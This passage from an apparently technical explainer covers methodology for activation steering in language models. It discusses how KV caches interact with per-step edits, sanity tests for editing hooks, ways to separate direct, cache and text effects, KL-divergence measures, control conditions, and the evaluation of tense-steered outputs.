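Beam search causes a different problem when a hook stores information for each row, such as the running average in the feedback gate of Eshraghi and colleagues. Beam search develops several candidate texts, called beams, and after each step keeps the most probable ones overall. Two surviving beams can come from the same parent, so the software copies and reorders the rows of the KV cache. Earlier edits move with the cache, but the hook's records do not. The second row may then hold a text that came from the first, while its running average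 still describes the discarded text. To prevent this, the hook must reorder its records in the same way as the cache. A constant steering vector works without this step, and greedy decoding and ordinary sampling avoid the problem.

### Reused prefixes and later chat turns

Many requests begin with the same system prompt, so a server can store its keys and values once and reuse them. This is called prefix caching, and vLLM's documentation describes an automatic version. If the server looks up stored entries by their tokens alone, a steered request can reuse entries computed without steering, and an unsteered request can reuse steered ones. That this error can happen is also an inference from how the caching works.

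If a steered request runs first and an unedited request reuses its altered keys and values from the cache, the edit also affects the baseline. If the unedited request runs first and the steered request reuses its normal cache entries, the model doesn't process those prompt tokens again, so the hook can't edit them. The clearest symptom is that results change when the researcher reverses the order of the two runs.

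The simplest way to avoid reusing cache entries across conditions is to turn off prefix caching during experiments. Otherwise, the server needs separate entries for each edit, or the researcher has to clear the cache between conditions. Starting a new request may not clear it. For example, OpenNMT's *Text generation* describes a cache for fixed system prompts that lasts until the program unloads the model.

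Chat programs often lose edits between turns, even when they don't use a prefix cache. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, the model writes a 100-token answer, and the hook edits positions 50 to 149, starting at the last prompt token. The program then saves the conversation as text, adds a 20-token question from the user, and processes all 170 tokens again without those edits.

A hook that starts at the last prompt token now starts at position 170, and positions 50 to 149 get new, unedited keys and values. A hook that edits every position it receives also steers the first 49 tokens and the user's new question, neither of which it had edited before. Keeping the old starting point of 50 restores the lost edits but still steers the question. The model's behaviour changes at the start of the second answer, although the vector and strength are the same, and a researcher could easily mistake this for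 fading or accumulation.

To keep the same edits in the next turn, the program can reuse the KV cache from the first turn and process only the new tokens. If it has to rebuild the cache, it needs a record of the strength at each edited position, which the hook can apply again during prefill. This record is valid only if the tokens haven't changed. According to TransformerLens's reference page, joined texts may not split into the same tokens as their parts. Some chat templates also remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns. The program should therefore save the token IDs and check that the rebuilt conversation has the same token at each recorded position.

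## How do researchers check that a per-step edit had the intended effect?

A steered answer can differ from an unedited one for reasons unrelated to what the steering vector represents. The hook may edit the wrong token, or the vector may just disrupt the model. Even an edit that works as planned may affect later tokens mainly through the text it has already produced. Each possibility needs its own test, and the code is a sensible place to start because an error there makes every later measurement useless.

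### Testing the code with edits that should do nothing

The simplest test is to set the edit's strength to zero. The hook then adds $0\cdot v$ wherever it would normally add $\alpha v$. Adding zero causes no rounding, so every next-token score should exactly equal the unedited model's, provided that two unedited runs with the same settings also match exactly. If the scores differ, the hook is probably doing something else as well, such as converting the activations to a lower precision.

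Patching in the model's own values can reveal a hook at the wrong token, which adding zero can't do because it changes nothing at any position. The researcher records the layer-20 vector at every position in an unedited run, runs the same text again, and has the hook put each vector back where it came from. The scores should stay the same. If the hook is off by one, it puts the vector for "the" at "mat", and the scores change. The vectors have to come from a separate run, since a hook that reads a vector and immediately writes it back passes the test at any position. *KV-Cache Patching* describes the equivalent for whole caches, where the patch would be a "null intervention" if the source and target were the same model.

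Both tests also pass if the hook never runs. To catch this fault, researchers can apply the edit at a thousand times its normal strength, which should turn the output into nonsense from the first token the edit can change.

| Fault | Strength zero | Model's own values | Very large strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hook never runs | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The hook edits the wrong token | Passes | Fails | May fail |
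| The hook also lowers the precision | Fails | Usually fails | Passes |

The next test compares cached generation with full recomputation. If both apply the same edits at the same positions, their log-probabilities should agree except for rounding error. To estimate that error, the researcher can run the unedited model both ways on a fixed text and note the largest difference. The edited runs should differ by about as much. If the unedited log-probabilities differ by at most 0.01 and the edited ones by 0.5, the edits probably differ between the two methods.

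*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) uses a similar test for a model whose cache depends on more than the text. Each generated token also receives a hidden state from the previous step, so reprocessing the text in the ordinary way doesn't reproduce the cache. The paper rebuilds the cache with several parallel passes and checks how often it leads to the same top-ranked next token as the original. On four answers averaging 420 tokens, three or four passes reduced the mismatch to close to the normal numerical difference between parallel and step-by-step processing. The top-ranked token can stay the same while its probability changes a lot, so a test of an editing hook should also compare the scores.

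The comparison also has to continue beyond the first prediction, because a recomputing run that wrongly edits only the last position matches the cached run on the first pass and starts to differ only on the second.

Measuring final accuracy can easily miss such errors. When Pustovit joined separately computed cache entries without correcting their positions, accuracy was 78%, compared with 84% for a single forward pass, so the model still appeared to work. Some methods change positions or attention masks on purpose. *KV-LTM* (2026) points out that these methods don't guarantee the same result as a fresh prefill, whereas appending new tokens to an unmodified cached prefix keeps the original positions. An exact match is therefore the right standard only if the method is meant to preserve the computation.

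### Switching the three routes separately

Once the code passes, the researcher can ask how the edit changed the output. The direct, cache and text effects each have a switch. The hook at the current token can be on or off, the cached states can be edited or clean, and the text can come from the edited or the original run. Crossing the three switches gives eight combinations:

1. The model writes one answer without the edit and one with it.
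2. The model processes each answer twice under teacher forcing, once with the hook and once without it. This produces an edited and a clean cache for each text.
3. The model makes its next prediction from each of the four caches, once with the hook on at the current token and once with it off.

The two answers usually differ in content, so their next tokens are hard to compare. The researcher can instead add the same question after both answers and measure the probability of a particular reply. The hook stays off while the model processes the question, except at the last token, where the researcher tests each answer with the hook on and with it off.

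Suppose an edit is meant to make a model's writing cheerful. The question at the end is whether the writer is in a good mood, and the table gives made-up probabilities of "yes".

| Text | Cache | Hook off | Hook on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clean | 10% | 60% |
| Original | Edited | 15% | 70% |
| Edited | Clean | 50% | 85% |
| Edited | Edited | 60% | 90% |

Turning on all three switches together raises the probability from 10% to 90%, an increase of 80 percentage points. If researchers turn the switches on one at a time and record each increase, the amount they attribute to each route depends on the order.

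| Order of switching | Direct effect | Cache effect | Text effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook, cache, text | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Hook, text, cache | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| Cache, hook, text | 55 | 5 | 20 |
| Cache, text, hook | 30 | 5 | 45 |
| Text, hook, cache | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Text, cache, hook | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Average | 41.7 | 6.7 | 31.7 |

If the researcher turns on the hook first and the cheerful text last, the direct effect looks two and a half times as large as the text effect. In the reverse order, the text effect is larger. Both orders are valid, but they give different results because the hook and the text can each produce much of the change alone, and each order counts the overlap toward whichever comes first.

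Some of this happens because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have no such limit, but on that scale the hook still adds 2.60 if it comes first and 1.79 if it comes last. Averaging each route's contribution over all six orders gives its Shapley value. These values treat the routes equally and add up to the total, but they hide the overlap, so it is better to publish the eight probabilities than the averages alone.

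Berg and Kaiser used part of this design. In each session, a model wrote about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. A steering vector for positive or negative feeling was active only while the model processed and wrote the turns about one of them. With steering off, the model then had to choose a zone. The measure was the margin

$$m=\ln p_S-\ln p_U,$$

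where $p_S$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities of naming the steered and the unsteered zone.

The researchers measured this margin with the original cache and again after reprocessing the same transcript without steering. The second margin reflects only the text effect, and the difference between the two is the cache effect in the edited text. In a second experiment, they measured the cache effect in the original text by having the model write all the passages without steering, then steering it only while rebuilding the cache.

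If the two routes overlapped heavily, these two cache effects would differ. Berg and Kaiser found that they were similar, although three models showed a detectable difference of 11% to 16% of the effect. The order problem was therefore small in this case, at least for the cache. The hook was always off at the choice, so the experiments cover four of the eight combinations and don't measure the direct effect.

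Researchers can also check an edit by making the text and the cache conflict. Berg and Kaiser took text generated under one sign of steering and rebuilt its cache under the opposite sign. This could reverse the model's choice of zone, even though the text still favoured the other zone.

### Measuring the effect on a fixed text

Teacher forcing feeds the edited and unedited runs the same fixed text, so random sampling adds no noise to the comparison. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "not" from 10% to 15%. One forward pass with the edit and one without it are enough to show the change. A researcher who instead sampled tokens and counted them would need about 700 samples per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Researchers still need to test many prompts, because prompts differ from one another.

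A single probability covers only one token. To compare whole predictions, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an unedited distribution $p$ and an edited one $q$ over the vocabulary, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\parallel q)=\sum_{w}p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the edit is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10% before the edit and 60% and 40% after it. The divergence is $0.9\ln1.5+0.1\ln0.25\approx0.23$. With the two distributions swapped, it is about 0.31, so a paper has to state which one comes first.

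Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, applied this measure to models that reason in a few internal vectors instead of written steps. The models, based on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen with up to 4 billion parameters, computed six such vectors before answering. The researchers replaced one vector with zeros, let the model recompute the later ones, and then fed it the correct answer token by token. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the effect of the edit is the average divergence

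$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{\text{unedited}}_{\ell}\parallel p^{\text{edited}}_{\ell}\right).$$

The researchers also stopped the reasoning after each later step and measured the divergence there to see how far an edit's influence travelled. In comparison models that wrote out their reasoning for school mathematics problems, at least 60% of the measured influence went to the next step. In the models that reasoned with internal vectors, much more of it skipped to later steps.

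This measure has two weaknesses that also matter for other editing experiments. It has no sign, so an edit that makes the correct answer more likely can receive the same value as one that makes it less likely. Averaging over tokens can also dilute an effect. The fixed text in one of the two kinds of model begins "The answer is". If an edit has no effect on those three words and changes only a one-token answer, with a divergence of 0.23, the average over the four tokens is about 0.06. Reporting each token's divergence separately, along with the change in the correct token's log-probability, avoids both problems.

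Li and colleagues also counted how often zeroing a step changed the model's final answer. On school mathematics, the answer changed in 10% to 20% of cases or more in several models, while on common-sense questions it changed in mostly under 10%. Zeros are an unusual input, which could itself have caused some of these changes, so they also tried five other edits using average vectors or random noise. In the two examples they show, the steps that mattered most were similar across edits, although weaker or noisier edits usually changed fewer answers.

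The choice of measurement can matter more than the choice of edit. Li and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions that the model sometimes answered "yes" and sometimes "no". When they scored both answers under teacher forcing, one already dominated at the early steps. A separate probe of the same internal vectors showed substantial support for both answers until the last step. A researcher who used only one of these measurements would draw a wrong or incomplete conclusion about when the model settles on an answer.

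### What a fixed text leaves out

Teacher forcing shows how an edit changes the model's predictions on a given text, but the edited model might never write that text. If the edit makes a different first word likely, the later predictions are measured on a continuation that the edited model would probably not generate freely. The choice of text therefore affects the result, and the crossed design shows how much by using both the unedited and the edited answer.

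A fixed text also can't fall into a loop. *KV-Cache Patching* used both methods and shows the difference. Its teacher-forced score places a patched model between a base model and a fine-tuned one:

$$s=\frac{D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{base}}+D_{\text{fine-tuned}}},$$

where each $D$ is the average KL divergence of the patched model's predictions from that model's. A score of 0 means identical to the base model and 1 means identical to the fine-tuned one. But a score of 0.5 could come from two divergences of 0.1 or from two divergences of 5. In the first case the patched model is close to both, and in the second it resembles neither. The paper acknowledges this limitation and notes that the score doesn't show whether the model would express the behaviour in its own text.

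To check for repetition loops, the study sampled 20 answers to each of 43 to 150 prompts per task. Most patches caused hardly any loops. The clearest exception was on a task that involved converting sentences into a formal notation. When the fine-tuned models used the base model's cache throughout, 17% to 41% of their answers ended in loops, such as the same label repeated over and over. A researcher who relied on fixed, correct answers would have missed these loops.

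For the same reason, a small average change under teacher forcing doesn't prove that an edit is harmless, as the replay of Vitenko's steered answers showed. Researchers can use free generation to see what the edited model does, and teacher forcing to help explain why.

### Choosing the control conditions

A large effect alone doesn't show that the content of the edit matters, so each control below changes one feature of the experiment and keeps most of it the same.

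| Control | An equally large effect would suggest that |
|---|---|
| A random direction of the same size | Any disturbance of this size is enough |
| A direction for an unrelated concept | Any meaningful direction is enough |
| The same direction with the opposite sign | The model reacts to steering in general |
| A patch with values from another prompt | The patch carries no information specific to the prompt |
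| The same edit at the wrong step | The timing doesn't matter |
| No edit, with a new sample | The outcome was common anyway |

Researchers need to compare the edit with more than one random direction, because a single one may happen to have an unusually large or small effect. Berg and Kaiser used 24, since with only a few, their results from a single question would have been hard to interpret for most of the seven models. They also asked each model which zone it preferred to avoid. This should reverse the effect if the model really prefers one zone, and it did in every model that had shown an effect with the original question. With both questions combined, the feeling vector had a larger effect than the strongest random direction in all seven models. If the feeling vector were no different from the random directions, it would rank first among the 25 only 4% of the time in any given model.

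Random directions are also a weak control because they probably mean little to the model. The same study therefore built vectors for three contrasts unrelated to feeling: indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. At equal size, these had smaller effects than the feeling vector in the five models that had shown a cache effect. Some shifted the choice the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted them. This suggests the model was avoiding the steered zone in general. If the researchers had tested only one sign, they could have mistaken this for an effect of the concept.

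Comparing different methods at equal edit size requires a common measure of size, because a strength of 5 can mean one thing for a steering vector and another for a method that changes a single feature. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the normalised distance between the original and edited activations, and compared methods at the same distance. For per-step edits, the methods should also edit the same number of tokens.

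The wrong-step control uses the same vector, strength and number of edits, but at other tokens. A strict version moves every edit one token later. An edit at "the" can change the next token, "mat", but an edit at "mat" comes too late to change it. If the effect remains after this shift, it may depend on the overall push rather than on when the edits happen. For patches, values from another prompt serve a similar purpose. The hallucination study had this control for its corrections but not for its corruptions.

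Researchers can easily measure how often a model gives the target answer when resampled without an edit, but this baseline is often missing. If the model gives the target answer in 40% of new samples without an edit, 45% with an edit is a weak result. Both conditions should use the same prompts, sampling settings, and number of samples.

More samples from the same prompt help less than the total suggests, because answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other. If $m$ answers per prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

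$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

If 50 prompts get 20 answers each, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is the 1,000 answers divided by 6.7, or about 150. *KV-Cache Patching* accounts for this correlation by resampling whole prompts when it computes its confidence intervals.

### Judging the finished text

When a model generates text freely, a person or a program has to judge whether each answer shows the intended behaviour. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* offers a careful example because it aims to change the grammar of verbs, which is easier to verify than cheerfulness or honesty. The study steers tense, which places an event in the past, present or future, and aspect, which describes the event's course, such as whether it is complete ("has driven") or still going on ("is driving").

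The experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At every generation step, a hook at one layer edits the activation at the last position. When the sentence is finished, the researchers remove the hook and feed the sentence to the model again. They then classify the new activations with probes trained on sentences with known tense and aspect. The second pass is essential because probes applied to activations from the steered run could detect the vector that the hook had added, whatever the model had written.

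The study counts an output as degenerate if it has no verb or repeats too many words or phrases. With $N$ outputs, of which the set $S$ has the target property and the set $D$ is degenerate, the four scores are

$$\text{success}=\frac{|S|}{N},\qquad \text{degenerate rate}=\frac{|D|}{N},$$

$$\text{efficacy}=\frac{|S\setminus D|}{N},\qquad \text{selectivity}=\frac{|S_F\setminus D|}{N}.$$

The symbol $\setminus$ means "without", and $S_F$ contains the successful outputs in which the other property stayed the same. Suppose 80 of 100 sentences have the target tense, 10 of those 80 are degenerate, and 40 of the remaining 70 keep their original aspect. Success is then 80%, efficacy 70% and selectivity 40%.

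In the open-ended task, the model only had to write any sentence. In the other two tasks, it received worked examples and had to repeat a sentence or convert it to another tense or aspect, so steering had to counteract the examples' influence.

| Efficacy in the open-ended task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 94% | 96% |
| Aspect | 66% | 51% |

In the tasks with worked examples, efficacy ranged from 18% for aspect to 73% for tense. Selectivity was below 50% on average, so steering one property often changed the other, even though the study found the two directions were almost at right angles.

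These results are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers searched over all layers and many strengths, then reported the combination with the highest efficacy. The open-ended task used 83 slightly different wordings of a request for a sentence. Some unedited sentences would have had the target tense by chance, so the scores would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for unedited output. In the other two tasks, the researchers avoided this problem by excluding sentences that already had the target property.

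### Errors that the scores missed

The researchers also read the outputs and found that steering can change the topic, which none of the four scores measures. In one example, Llama wrote about a sunset over the ocean when unedited, and about a 25-year-old vegetarian when steered towards the present tense. The steered sentence has the right tense, a verb and little repetition, so it counts as a success. With two other prompts, the same steering produced a sentence about a 25-year-old student. The edit seems to have pushed the model towards a stock sentence as well as the present tense.

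To measure such topic shifts, the study compared steered and unsteered outputs with BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. The average score was 0.56 in the open-ended task, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for conversion. Open-ended prompts leave more room for the content to change, and any early change of wording can alter the rest of the sentence. Steering with random vectors of equal size would therefore show how much of the drop in similarity comes from the tense vector itself.

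Fluency scores don't detect this kind of error, because the vegetarian sentence is fluent. A broader quality score may miss it too. Bhalla and colleagues asked a language model to rate grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, and checked its ratings against those of people and a grammar checker. They found that edits often made the text less coherent and that a simple written prompt did better. But a sentence about a vegetarian is as relevant to "write a sentence" as one about a sunset, so researchers can detect the change only by comparing the edited output with the unedited output.

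The tense and aspect study ended with a small test of which tokens to edit. It covered two target tenses and three examples for each of the two tasks with worked examples. The next table shows one example from each task, in which researchers steered Llama towards the past tense by adding a vector. Without steering, Llama's output was "It is snowing." in both examples.

| Tokens edited | Repeating "It is snowing." | Converting "It was snowing." to the present |
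|---|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt's last sentence | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Last prompt token | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Generated token before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| First generated verb token | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Newest token throughout generation | It was a day… | It was a year… |

Editing at "It" worked in both tasks, as expected, because an edit first affects the next token. An edit at "is" can only affect the following word, "snowing", which is the same in both tenses. When the hook kept applying the vector after "was", the sentence already had the right tense, and the text stopped being about the snow. Three examples per task are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they show that the same vector can succeed, have no effect or disrupt a sentence depending on where it is applied.

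The researchers also tried an edit that subtracted the present-tense direction while adding the past-tense one. When they applied it at the newest token throughout the conversion task, Llama changed a sentence about snow to "It was raining." This output succeeds on all four scores because it is in the past tense, keeps the original aspect, contains a verb and repeats nothing. The scores don't measure whether the rest of the sentence's meaning was preserved.
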